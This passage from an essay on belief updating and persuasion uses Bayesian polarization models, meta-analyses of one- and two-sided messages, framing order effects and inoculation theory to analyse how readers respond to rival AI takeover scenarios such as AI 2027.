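Any such study would also need to track people for some time. The X users who switched to the algorithmic feed then followed new accounts, which kept supplying them with similar posts. Similarly, someone who enjoys *AI 2027* may subscribe to its authors' newsletters and read their replies to critics. Much of a scenario's influence could come from this later reading, which a survey taken the day people read the scenario would miss.

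## Models in which reasonable people diverge because they trust sources differently

Two people can follow Bayes' rule, read the same two texts and end up further apart. Suppose Reader A gives an AI takeover a probability of 60 percent and Reader B gives it 20 percent. Both read a takeover scenario and then a counter-scenario. Reader A finds the takeover scenario more convincing, and gives the two texts likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/1.5. Reader B finds the counter-scenario more convincing, and gives them 1.5 and 1/3. This table shows their odds of a takeover, with the probabilities in brackets:

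| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 1.5 (60%) | 0.25 (20%) |
| After the takeover scenario | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 (82%) | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 (27%) |
| After the counter-scenario as well | 4.5 ÷ 1.5 = 3 (75%) | 0.375 ÷ 3 = 0.125 (11%) |

The takeover scenario raised both estimates and the counter-scenario lowered both, so neither text backfired. But the gap between the two readers grew from 40 to 64 percentage points, and each ended up further towards their own side. Reading the texts in the other order would give the same result.

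If both readers had found the two texts equally convincing, with ratios of 3 and 1/3, the ratios would have cancelled out, leaving A at 60 percent and B at 20. If both had found the takeover scenario more convincing, with ratios of 3 and 1/1.5, A would have risen to 75 percent and B to 33. They polarize only because they disagree about which text deserves more weight.

### Detecting the pattern in an experiment

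Researchers who tested one text at a time could easily miss this, because each text on its own moves both readers in the same direction. To detect it, they need one group that reads both texts and a control group that reads neither, with worried and doubtful people in each. They can then estimate the effect of reading both texts on worried readers and on doubtful readers, and test whether the two effects differ. Statisticians call this difference an interaction between reading the pair and prior belief. In the example, the pair raises A's log-odds by 0.69 and lowers B's by 0.69, an interaction of 1.39. An interaction counts as polarization only if the worried readers also move up and the doubtful ones move down. The test should use log-odds, because readers who agree about a text can still move by different numbers of percentage points.

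Earlier experiments found mixed results on whether people give more weight to their own side. Senator Paul's article on the flat tax moved Republicans about twice as much as Democrats, as this example would suggest. But in Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment, each side changed its views more in response to reports it disagreed with.

### Partial trust

Readers A and B may differ because they trust different authors. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, model someone who hears how a source works but only partly believes it. This person gives a probability τ to the description being right, and 1 − τ to some other explanation of the message. The probability of receiving the message is then

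τ × (probability if the description is right) + (1 − τ) × (probability under the other explanation).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful authors would publish a convincing takeover scenario with probability 0.8 if the world were heading for a takeover and 0.2 if it were not. A reader who trusted them completely would use a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that authors who only wanted attention would publish it with probability 0.5 in either case. A reader whose trust is 5/6 then gets probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, a ratio of 3, while a reader whose trust is 1/3 gets 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. These are the ratios that A and B gave the takeover scenario. Swapping the two levels of trust gives their ratios for the counter-scenario.

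A reader with complete trust considers only the ratio of the two probabilities. A reader with partial trust also gives less weight to an improbable message. If careful authors would publish the scenario with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, the ratio under complete trust is still 4, but the reader whose trust is 5/6 uses a ratio of only 1.5. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message asking for money, which seems more like a scam if it comes from a sibling who rarely texts. They cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which people changed their beliefs less, on average, when the message was rarer but the ratio was the same. A scenario that seems outlandish to readers may therefore change their beliefs less, even if they trusted its authors at first.

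Noor and Yang also prove that if everyone trusts a source equally and has the same alternative explanation, two conflicting messages from it will move everyone in the same direction or not at all, whatever they believed before. Such messages can reinforce opposing views only if people's alternative explanations depend on their prior beliefs. Before showing readers rival AI scenarios, researchers should therefore ask how much they trust each team. If worried readers trust each team as much as doubtful readers do, this kind of model gives no reason to expect polarization.

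### A hidden second question

What evidence means can depend on a second question, such as whether its source is trustworthy. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One believes that Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other believes that Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better. They agree about chess, and each reasons correctly from a different starting belief.

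Jern and his co-authors draw such problems as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which variables affect the probability of others. H is the disputed claim, D is the evidence and V is the second question. They assume two people agree on the arrows and the probabilities attached to them, and can differ only in their starting beliefs about variables with no arrow leading into them.

Under these assumptions, people can move in opposite directions only if one of those starting variables can affect the evidence by a route that bypasses H. Jern and colleagues examine seven networks with a second variable, and three of them meet this condition:

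- H and V both affect D, as in the chess example.
- V affects both H and D, but H does not affect D. In this case V needs more than two possible values.
- V affects both H and D, and H also affects D.

In the other four, every route to the evidence passes through H, so the two people must agree about which way the evidence points.

To see how often this happens, the researchers assigned random probabilities to the three networks 20,000 times in each of six simulations. The two simulated people diverged in 5 to 12 percent of cases. So divergence can occur without carefully chosen probabilities, but the simulations don't measure how often real disputes take this form.

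One of the networks could explain polarization in the 1979 death penalty study. Suppose a supporter is 80 percent sure that executions deter murder and 80 percent sure that most experts believe the opposite. An opponent is 80 percent sure that executions do not deter murder and 80 percent sure that most experts believe they do. Both assume that a study has a 90 percent chance of finding the truth if the experts are right, but only a 50 percent chance if they are wrong, because researchers' bias then interferes.

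Two conflicting studies have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong, so the conflict makes both people more confident that the experts are wrong. Since each thinks the experts are probably on the other side, the supporter's belief in deterrence rises from 80 to 88 percent and the opponent's falls from 20 to 12.

Each study, read alone, would still move both people in the same direction. The supporter would give the favourable study a ratio of about 3.2 and the unfavourable one about 1/2, while the opponent would give them about 2 and 1/3.2. These ratios are close to those of Readers A and B, although neither person here assumes that their own side does better research.

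Jern and colleagues claim only that the data cannot rule out that the students reasoned this way. The evidence for the polarization they explain is also weak, because it rests on self-reported change.

### Doctors with different patients in mind

Jern and colleagues then tested whether people reason this way when they know the relevant probabilities. They asked 417 people on Mechanical Turk to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases. Two, L1 and L2, belonged to one class, and Y1 and Y2 belonged to another. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, said which class they thought the patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two conflicting test results.

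The researchers illustrate the problem with two doctors. Doctor A believes that the probabilities of L1, L2, Y2 and Y1 are 5, 30, 25 and 40 percent, so class L has a 35 percent chance. Doctor B has the same numbers in reverse order, so class L has a 65 percent chance. If a test names the correct disease 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities for class L:

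| Test results | Doctor A (starts at 35%) | Doctor B (starts at 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and Y1 | 18% | 82% |
| L2 and Y2 | 50% | 50% |

Doctor A considers L1 rare and Y1 common, so when the tests indicate these two diseases, A dismisses the result for L1. Doctor B dismisses the result for Y1. When the tests indicate L2 and Y2, neither doctor has a strong reason to prefer one result, and their beliefs converge. So the same two people can polarize or moderate, depending on which mixed evidence they receive.

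The participants partly followed this pattern. Some had to say which test was more likely to be right before giving their final answer. In that group, 43 percent became more certain when they should have under Bayes' rule, compared with 22 percent of a control group for whom the results should have cancelled out. When they should have become less certain, 63 percent did, compared with 39 percent of the control group. Among participants who weren't asked the extra question, the differences were still statistically significant, but even those who should have become more certain most often became less certain.

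In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 314 people. Again, people who should have become more certain were more likely to do so than the control group (45 percent against 31 percent). But their average certainty was only about 2 points higher than the control group's on a scale from −100 to 100, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who should have become less certain averaged 32 points below the control group.

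People therefore polarized less than ideal reasoners would have. Gelpí and colleagues found that the model closest to people's answers describes a reasoner who considers only two possible explanations at a time. In this task, such a reasoner changes their beliefs less than full Bayesian reasoning requires. They suggest this could help explain why polarization is hard to produce in experiments, even when Bayes' rule predicts it.

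### Witnesses who may be copying each other

People can also disagree about how many separate sources there are. If three witnesses reach the same conclusion independently and each one's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If two of them are repeating the third, the combined ratio is only 2.

Suppose three experts warn of an AI takeover and three others dismiss it, and each independent opinion doubles or halves a reader's odds of a takeover. One reader thinks the first three worked independently and the others copied each other, so she multiplies her odds by 8 × 1/2 = 4. Another reader thinks the reverse and multiplies his odds by 2 × 1/8 = 1/4. Their odds can move in opposite directions even if both readers consider all six experts equally honest and competent.

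*Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* reports a preregistered experiment on conflicting testimony from two groups. As a Bayesian network had predicted, people's beliefs could polarize when they disagreed about which group's members were more independent. This could easily happen with AI forecasts, since sceptics and worried readers may each suspect that the people on the other side all belong to one community and repeat its arguments.

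### Trust that falls with disagreement

None of these models explains why people come to trust different sources. Perhaps they judge a source by whether they agree with it. This may be reasonable, because people who trust their own judgement have some reason to doubt anyone who reaches a different conclusion.

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulated groups of 2 to 20 scientists who want to know whether a new method works better than an old one that succeeds half the time. The new method really is better. Scientists who believe this test it and share their results with everyone, while the others keep using the old method and learn nothing new themselves. When a scientist hears a colleague's results, the probability they give to the reported evidence E being real is

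1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E)).

Here P(E) is how probable the listener thought E was before the report, d is the distance between the two scientists' beliefs, and m sets how quickly trust falls with distance. If they hold the same belief, d is 0 and the listener accepts the report completely. Once m × d reaches 1, the formula gives P(E), so the listener ignores the report.

When m was 0, the groups always reached a consensus. When m was 1, they still did, but took two or three times as long as with full trust. A permanent split requires m to be above 1. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the simulations ended in a stable split, 40 percent in agreement on the truth and 10 percent in agreement on the wrong answer. They point out that these shares depend heavily on the settings.

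In their worked example, one scientist gives the new method a 60 percent chance of being better and another gives it 30 percent. The first tests it and gets good results, which raise their beliefs to 88 and 45 percent. The gap has grown from 30 to 43 points, so the second scientist will trust the first's next report less. Both beliefs moved in the same direction, so this is not yet polarization. But when two colleagues report conflicting results in the same round, scientists with high beliefs tend to raise them and those with low beliefs tend to lower them, as Readers A and B did.

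O'Connor and Weatherall see this kind of distrust in the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Doctors on both sides want to help the same patients and can read the same studies, but they disagree about whether the infection can outlast a short course of antibiotics. One side thinks its opponents are quacks, and the other thinks its opponents serve industry interests.

They also tried a version in which listeners distrust distant colleagues so much that they treat a report as evidence for the opposite. They compare this to a 2016 study in which John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky found that conservatives moved away from the scientific consensus on climate change after learning about it. That would be a backfire effect, which larger correction experiments have rarely found, so the version in which people ignore their opponents is probably more realistic.

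Disagreement on one subject can also reduce trust on another. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extended the model to scientists who hold several unrelated beliefs and trust those who share them. The scientists split into factions that disagree on several subjects at once. Readers may likewise discount a scenario's claims about AI because they dislike its authors' politics.

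### Why a Bayesian cannot see it coming

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst objects that differences in trust and background beliefs cannot explain why people can often predict how their own views will change. Before reading Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* and Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the 21st Century*, Dorst could tell that Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and Piketty would make him less so. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a philosophical distinction that most at Harvard rejected. Cohen had no opinion about it, but could have predicted which opinion he would form at each university.

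Standard Bayesians cannot make such predictions about themselves. Their current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

P(H) = E[P_later(H)].

A reader's current estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold after reading. This is called the martingale property. Suppose Reader B is at 20 percent and sees a 60 percent chance that the two texts will lower that estimate to 11 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases, B must expect to end up at 33 percent on average, because 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 33 is about 20. If B were certain of ending at 11 percent, B's estimate should already be 11 percent.

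An outsider who knows more can still predict the change. In the medical example, anyone who has seen the test results can tell that the doctors' beliefs will move apart. The doctors cannot know this beforehand, because different results would have moved them differently. Dorst therefore argues that predictable polarization needs a different explanation from the one Jern and colleagues give. He makes the same objection to the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra, who also explain polarization by differences in background beliefs. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, people's beliefs can drift predictably, but Dorst objects that these people update in ways they should expect to make their beliefs less accurate.

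Dorst's objection matters for AI scenarios because most readers know the authors' conclusion before they start. A Bayesian reader has already taken that conclusion into account, so only arguments that are better or worse than expected can change their beliefs. If worried people reliably became more worried after reading a takeover scenario, and could have predicted this, differences in trust would not explain the change. Such differences could explain why worried and doubtful readers gave different weight to an argument that surprised both groups.

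### Evidence that is hard to interpret

Dorst's own explanation is that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning even a rational person should be unsure how to respond to it. He illustrates this with a puzzle in which someone has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make a word. A fair coin toss determined whether it can, so she starts out 50 percent confident that there is a word. If there is one, she finds it half the time.

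| What happens | Probability | Standard Bayesian's belief in a word | Belief in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

In Dorst's model, a string that can be completed tends to look like a word, and Haley should take that into account even if she cannot find the answer. But she cannot be sure she has judged its appearance correctly, so after a failed search she does not know whether her confidence that it can be completed should be 33 or 67 percent. Her beliefs are never less accurate than the standard Bayesian's and are sometimes more accurate. On average, though, her confidence rises by 8 points, and she can know this in advance. After a long series of such puzzles, she could predictably become confident that most of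 the strings could be completed.

Dorst thinks something similar happens when people look for flaws in an argument. If they find one, they know how to judge the argument, but if they find none, they may have missed one. Prior beliefs can make it easier to spot flaws in opposing arguments. A sceptic who searches a takeover scenario for mistakes could therefore become more sceptical over time, even though each search was a sensible way to look for the truth.

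A standard Bayesian would reply that Haley learns only that her search failed, so she should be 33 percent confident that there is a word, whether or not there is one. If she can tell the two cases apart, she has learned something more, and a fuller description of her evidence would restore the martingale property. Dorst answers that people can respond to hints without being certain what the hints were. For example, someone who misses a word and then hears the answer often feels that they should have seen it.

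Even if Haley knows about the drift, correcting for it by returning to the standard Bayesian's answers would make her less accurate, because her answers differ from the Bayesian's only when she has missed a word.

People may not respond to hints as well as the model assumes. If Haley stayed at 50 percent after every failed search, her average belief would rise even further, to 62.5 percent, but she would be less accurate overall than the standard Bayesian. Predictable drift can therefore come from good or bad reasoning, and we can't tell which from the drift alone. Dorst's examples also involve long series of searches or years among like-minded people. Someone who reads two scenarios has much less opportunity to drift.

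### Motivated reasoning or differing trust

The main rival to these explanations is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to reach conclusions they want to be true. Much of the evidence psychologists cite for motivated reasoning fits these explanations too. As Lord and colleagues accepted in 1979, people with different background beliefs should rate the same study differently. Their example was reports of miraculous virgin births, which everyone has reason to doubt. They objected to students using their biased ratings to strengthen the beliefs that had caused the bias.

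Jern and colleagues reply that the doctors in their example do the same thing, and are right to. Doctor A dismisses a test result because it is improbable, then becomes more confident in the original diagnosis. This would be a mistake only if A treated the dismissed result as certainly wrong. The experiment also shows that people can become more certain after seeing mixed evidence about invented diseases, which they have no reason to care about. Polarization therefore does not require motives, though they may still contribute to it on subjects people care about.

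Some patterns would be irrational whatever people believed about the source. Jern and colleagues imagine a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. To test for this pattern in readers, researchers could tell worried people that they will receive one of two opposing texts and choose the text at random. If both texts made them more worried than a control group, differences in trust could not explain the result. Guess and Coppock's experiments used a similar design, and nearly all of the effects they estimated were in the direction of the evidence. That counts against the crudest form of motivated reasoning, but not against a milder one in which people give unwelcome evidence too little weight.

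Researchers can detect the milder form by changing people's motives while keeping the evidence the same. In a second experiment, Gelpí and colleagues gave 1,206 people problems with the same structure as the medical one, such as working out why lakes in their state were becoming acidic. Half of the participants read that one of the possible causes would raise their taxes by 5 percent if it was responsible. This made the problem feel more relevant but did not significantly affect how they updated their beliefs. Models that included motivated reasoning fitted the answers worse than the best model without it.

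But an imaginary tax is a weak motive compared with a career or a political identity. The researchers also found that liberals and moderates were more inclined from the start to blame human activity for acidic lakes and soil, whatever the chart showed. If motives affect beliefs mainly before people see new evidence, an experiment on updating would miss most of the motives' influence.

Researchers could also vary the source and keep the argument the same. A well-known AI safety researcher and a well-known sceptic could both agree to put their names to the same counter-scenario, with each reader shown only one name. If differences in trust explain the disagreement, worried readers should give the text more weight when it carries the safety researcher's name. If they resist it because they dislike its conclusion, the name should make little difference.

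Even a clear result would not explain why worried readers distrusted the sceptic. They might have good reasons, or they might have come to distrust sceptics because they disliked what sceptics said. Asking about trust before the experiment would not settle this, because that dislike could have shaped their trust years earlier. Comparing readers' trust with the authors' forecasting records would help. If readers distrust forecasters whose past predictions were as accurate as those of the forecasters they trust, even after seeing the scores, then differences in reliability do not justify their distrust.

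## Messages that give one side, both sides, or both sides with a rebuttal

Authors have little control over whether readers trust them, but they can decide what to do with the other side's arguments. A one-sided message leaves them out. A non-refutational two-sided message mentions them without answering them, and a refutational two-sided message states them and then answers them. Here is how each type might argue that an AI takeover is likely:

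| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| One-sided | AI systems will soon do AI research better than people can. They may then pursue goals that nobody gave them, and people will be unable to stop them. |
| Non-refutational two-sided | AI systems will soon do AI research better than people can, and may then pursue goals that nobody gave them. On the other hand, new technologies have usually taken decades to spread. |
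| Refutational two-sided | Some people think AI will spread too slowly for a takeover, because factories took decades to adopt electric motors. But AI companies can use a new system in their own research the day they finish it, so slow adoption elsewhere would not hold them back. |

### From wartime radio to meta-analysis

In early 1945, the US Army worried that its soldiers expected an easy victory over Japan. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues played soldiers one of two radio programmes, both arguing that the war would last at least two years after Germany's surrender. One programme gave only reasons to expect a long war. The other also gave reasons to expect a short one, such as Japan's shipping losses. On average, the two programmes changed soldiers' estimates by about the same amount. But the one-sided programme worked better on soldiers who already expected a long war,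 and the two-sided programme worked better on those who did not.

Japan surrendered about three months after Germany, so both programmes had persuaded soldiers of something false. Studies of message design measure how far people move towards a message's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is true.

If Hovland's pattern were general, one-sided texts would tend to widen disagreement in a mixed audience, because they would mostly move people who already agreed. Later researchers found it more useful to ask whether a two-sided message answers the opposing arguments. *Testing a model of message sidedness*, from 1990, compared the three types using 17 messages. Two-sided messages with a rebuttal persuaded people most, followed by one-sided messages and then two-sided messages without a rebuttal. The communication researcher Mike Allen found the same order in a 1991 meta-analysis.

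Daniel O'Keefe summarizes his larger 1999 meta-analysis in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Across 42 studies, messages that gave both sides and rebutted the opposing one were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, messages that gave both sides without a rebuttal were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of −0.05.

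These differences are small. If readers' estimates of the chance of a takeover have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a correlation of 0.08 means that the refutational version leaves readers about 4 points closer to the author's conclusion than the one-sided version does. A version that mentions objections without answering them leaves readers about 2.5 points further from that conclusion than the one-sided version does. Both figures compare two versions of a message, so even a one-sided text could have a large effect compared with reading nothing.

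The results also vary a lot between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed all 107 comparisons and found an average correlation of −0.002, because the gain from answering objections and the loss from leaving them unanswered almost exactly cancelled out. Their prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect in 95 percent of similar future studies, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. With the same standard deviation as before, either the one-sided or the two-sided text could be more persuasive by up to about 14 points in the next comparison.

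Some of that range comes from mixing the two kinds of two-sided message, but separating studies by their conditions seldom makes results predictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 30 choices that authors face, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. They found 52 statistically significant average effects for particular kinds of message or audience, but for 49 of them the prediction interval still included effects in both directions. Answering objections therefore slightly improves an author's chances of persuading readers, but it may not help in a given text.

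Small studies can easily miss such a difference. Researchers need about 1,200 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08, but the median study in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review had 161.

### Advertising and later evidence

O'Keefe also found that messages that raise objections and rebut them make their writers seem more credible than one-sided messages do. When the objections go unanswered, the result depends on the subject. An advertisement that mentions a fault without answering it seems more credible than a one-sided advertisement and is about as persuasive. On political and social questions, raising objections without answering them makes a message less credible and less persuasive. People probably expect advertisers to hide faults, so an admission surprises them. They may expect someone writing about public policy to have an answer.

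A 2006 meta-analysis by the marketing researcher Martin Eisend was more favourable to two-sided advertising, finding that it also improved people's attitudes to the brand and their intention to buy. An AI scenario is more like the political messages, because its readers have to decide whether a disputed claim is true.

Newer work mostly supports answering objections. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) combined 76 studies of texts that state a scientific misconception and explain why it is wrong. These texts reduced misconceptions more than texts without a refutation did, and none of the 26 study features tested detectably changed the size of this advantage. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, an experiment on false health claims, people also agreed slightly more with corrections that stated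 and rebutted a counterargument. Both papers dealt with claims that scientists consider settled. Experts still disagree about AI takeover, so a rebuttal on that subject cannot appeal to a scientific consensus.

*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) found no advantage for two-sided messages in three experiments with a total of 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. In the third, some people read only that the evidence as a whole shows that homeopathy works no better than a placebo. Others also read about individual studies that seemed to show that it works. The one-sided message changed the most minds, and most versions of the two-sided message did significantly worse. The supportive studies gave believers evidence for their view, and learning that most of the evidence pointed the other way did not fully offset it.

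### Why answering objections might help

Researchers most often explain the effect by credibility. Readers who expect authors to hide weak points may take an admission as a sign of honesty. *Understanding two-sided persuasion* (Eisend, 2007) used meta-analytic data to test several explanations of how two-sided advertising works, and found that a simple model based on this idea applied widely. But O'Keefe's results suggest that credibility alone is not enough, because advertisements that admitted a fault seemed more honest without being more persuasive.

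Acknowledging readers' views may also make them feel more open than they are. In experiments by the psychologists Mengran Xu and Richard Petty, people with strong opinions said they were more open to the other side after reading a message that acknowledged their position. Xu and Petty did not find the same effect on the readers' attitudes.

A rebuttal may also stop readers from arguing back. A sceptic who thinks that technologies spread slowly will probably think of that objection while reading a one-sided takeover scenario. If the author answers it, the sceptic has one less reason to dismiss the rest. Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis found that two-sided advertisements provoked fewer negative thoughts, which fits this explanation. It would also explain why unanswered objections make a message less persuasive, since they give some readers a counterargument they had not thought of.

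This mechanism requires a good answer to the objection, especially if readers are paying attention. O'Keefe describes many experiments in which researchers made a topic more personally relevant so that people would think harder about it. The harder people thought, the more persuasive good arguments became relative to poor ones. So a reader who has followed AI for years is more likely to notice when an author rebuts a weak version of an objection.

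The third explanation is that rebuttals help readers answer objections they meet later. Most of these studies can't test this because they survey people right after they read the message. Experiments on inoculation, which refutes a weakened form of an argument before people meet the full one, provide more direct evidence.

### Rival messages together or weeks apart

In public debates, people usually get each side's arguments from a different author. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman have studied this using frames, which are messages that emphasize one consideration in a dispute. For example, one person might describe an extremist group's planned rally as a matter of free speech, and another as a threat to public safety.

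In experiments Chong and Druckman published in 2007, on a rally of this kind and on limits to urban growth, strong opposing frames largely cancelled each other out when people read them together. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. A weak frame could even backfire when it appeared with a strong opposing one. The researchers judged strength by how effective other people found each frame, so a "strong" frame could still be misleading.

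In two further experiments published in 2010, the opposing messages arrived days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

How long this advantage lasts depends on how the second message fades. Suppose *AI 2027* raises a reader's estimate by 6 percentage points and *AI as Normal Technology* lowers it by 6. Each effect falls by half over ten days and then stays constant, which is roughly the pattern in Coppock's survey experiments. A reader who starts at 20 percent would have these estimates:

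| | Story first | Essay first |
|---|---|---|
| After the first text | 26% | 14% |
| Ten days later | 23% | 17% |
| After the second text | 17% | 23% |
| Another ten days later | 20% | 20% |

A researcher who surveyed readers right after the second text would conclude that it was more persuasive than the first, but ten days later the order would make no difference. The numbers are invented, and the effects of the two texts might fade at different rates. Still, studies of rival scenarios should include a later survey.

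Chong and Druckman found that the later message influenced some people more than others. In one experiment, about the Patriot Act, they asked some people to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, and others to rate how dynamic each statement was. The first group formed opinions as they read and tended to keep them when the opposing message arrived. The second group moved more towards the later message.

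The homeopathy experiments show that a question between two messages can also make the second more persuasive. After reading the first message, some people rated how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy. Among them, those who had first read about the supportive studies were 18 percentage points more likely to give up their belief than those who had first read that homeopathy does not work. Without the question, the order made no significant difference. People who had just called the research trustworthy may have found it awkward to dismiss it when it contradicted them.

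These results are compatible because the two questions commit people to different things. Rating their support for a law makes that opinion harder to abandon, while rating the research makes its later findings harder to reject. Asking readers for a takeover estimate between two AI scenarios might therefore weaken the effect of the second scenario. Researchers could check this by asking only a random half of the readers.

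The later message's advantage may also depend on researchers controlling what people read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, ran an experiment on health care policy in which some participants could choose further articles themselves. These participants kept the opinions they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames. Someone who reads *AI 2027* and then looks for more on the subject may be hard to persuade by the time they find a counter-scenario.

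### *AI 2027* and its authors' reply to critics

*AI 2027* is one-sided about how soon AI could become powerful enough to take over. Its two endings separate only after AI has overtaken humans at AI research, so neither describes a world in which that takes decades. On whether such AI would take over, the story is closer to a non-refutational two-sided message, although a different ending is not an opposing argument. Humans stay in charge in one of the endings, and both outcomes are presented with no case against either. The reasons for the fast timeline are in the team's separate forecasts.

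The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a clear example of a refutational two-sided message. The team lists six claims from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and answers them one at a time, quoting long passages.

The first claim is that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods, partly because more complex models are harder to test for safety. They also described a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

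The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most cautious users, and that the boldest will determine the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool. It adds that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies know how to use their own systems and face little regulation, so slow adoption elsewhere would not stop them from using AI to speed up AI research.

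Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some knowledge takes time to acquire, however good AI becomes. Their example is self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades of gradual testing because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to AI needing far more data than people do, and says future systems may need much less.

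The team concedes that robots and factories will take longer to change than office work, and that AI research could suffer from conformity. It also agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's role in AI research will grow gradually, but points out that gradual growth can still be extremely fast.

The meta-analytic evidence suggests that presenting both sides with a rebuttal should persuade readers slightly better than a one-sided defence of *AI 2027*, but the rebuttal may not answer the other side's actual position. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that it focuses on the wrong disagreements. The AI Futures Project considers it crucial whether AI can keep improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even a self-improving AI would face external obstacles that better technical design could not remove.

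Narayanan and Kapoor also think Scott Alexander's reply misreads their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander argued that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor count the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability, so they do not think biology sets the limit.

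A rebuttal can quote an opponent at length and still misunderstand their position. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended restating an opponent's position fairly enough that the opponent feels understood and becomes easier to persuade. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* tested accurate and inaccurate restatements on people watching others argue, so it did not measure the effect on the opponent. Most readers of the AI Futures Project's reply are also onlookers, and they may find a rebuttal convincing even when the people it is aimed at do not recognize their own view in it.

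A rebuttal can quote the other side accurately and reply with a true point without settling the dispute. The AI Futures Project quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's point that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. It replies that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from an AI in a single session. Both points can be right, and testing which measure better predicts AI's effects requires comparing each with what happens later. An experiment on how persuasive readers find the exchange does not make that comparison.

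## Refuting an argument before the reader meets it

Someone who reads the AI Futures Project's reply to *AI as Normal Technology* before the essay itself first sees the essay's arguments alongside rebuttals, which could make the essay less persuasive when they read it. Psychologists call this inoculation. William McGuire, an American psychologist, developed the theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which prepare the body for a virus by exposing it to a weakened form.

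### McGuire's truisms

McGuire thought that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding opposing arguments. If nobody ever disputes a belief, people hold it very confidently but have no practice in defending it, much as someone raised without germs has no immunity. McGuire tested this with "cultural truisms", such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal.

An inoculation combines a sense of threat, the realization that others may attack one's belief, with a message that states and refutes some weak objections to it. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, people need enough threat to start defending their belief, but more threat than that does not necessarily make them more resistant. The objections themselves can create the threat without an explicit warning.

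McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, told 168 students that they were taking a test of analytic thinking. They read passages of about 600 words on four health truisms and underlined the main points. A supportive passage gave two reasons for the truism, while a refutational one stated two objections and answered them. The attack that followed used either the same two objections or two new ones. Students who read nothing about a truism rated their belief in it at 12.44 on average on a 15-point scale. These are the averages after an attack:

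| Read before the attack | Attack used the refuted objections | Attack used new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive passage | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational passage | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive, then refutational | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutational, then supportive | 11.35 | 11.19 |

The refutational passage gave almost complete protection against the objections it had answered, but none against new ones. Students resisted new objections better if they had also read reasons for the truism. The supportive passage alone gave little protection, even though it raised belief to 13.48 among students who read no attack. So how convinced people feel just after reading can be a poor guide to how well their belief will survive an objection.

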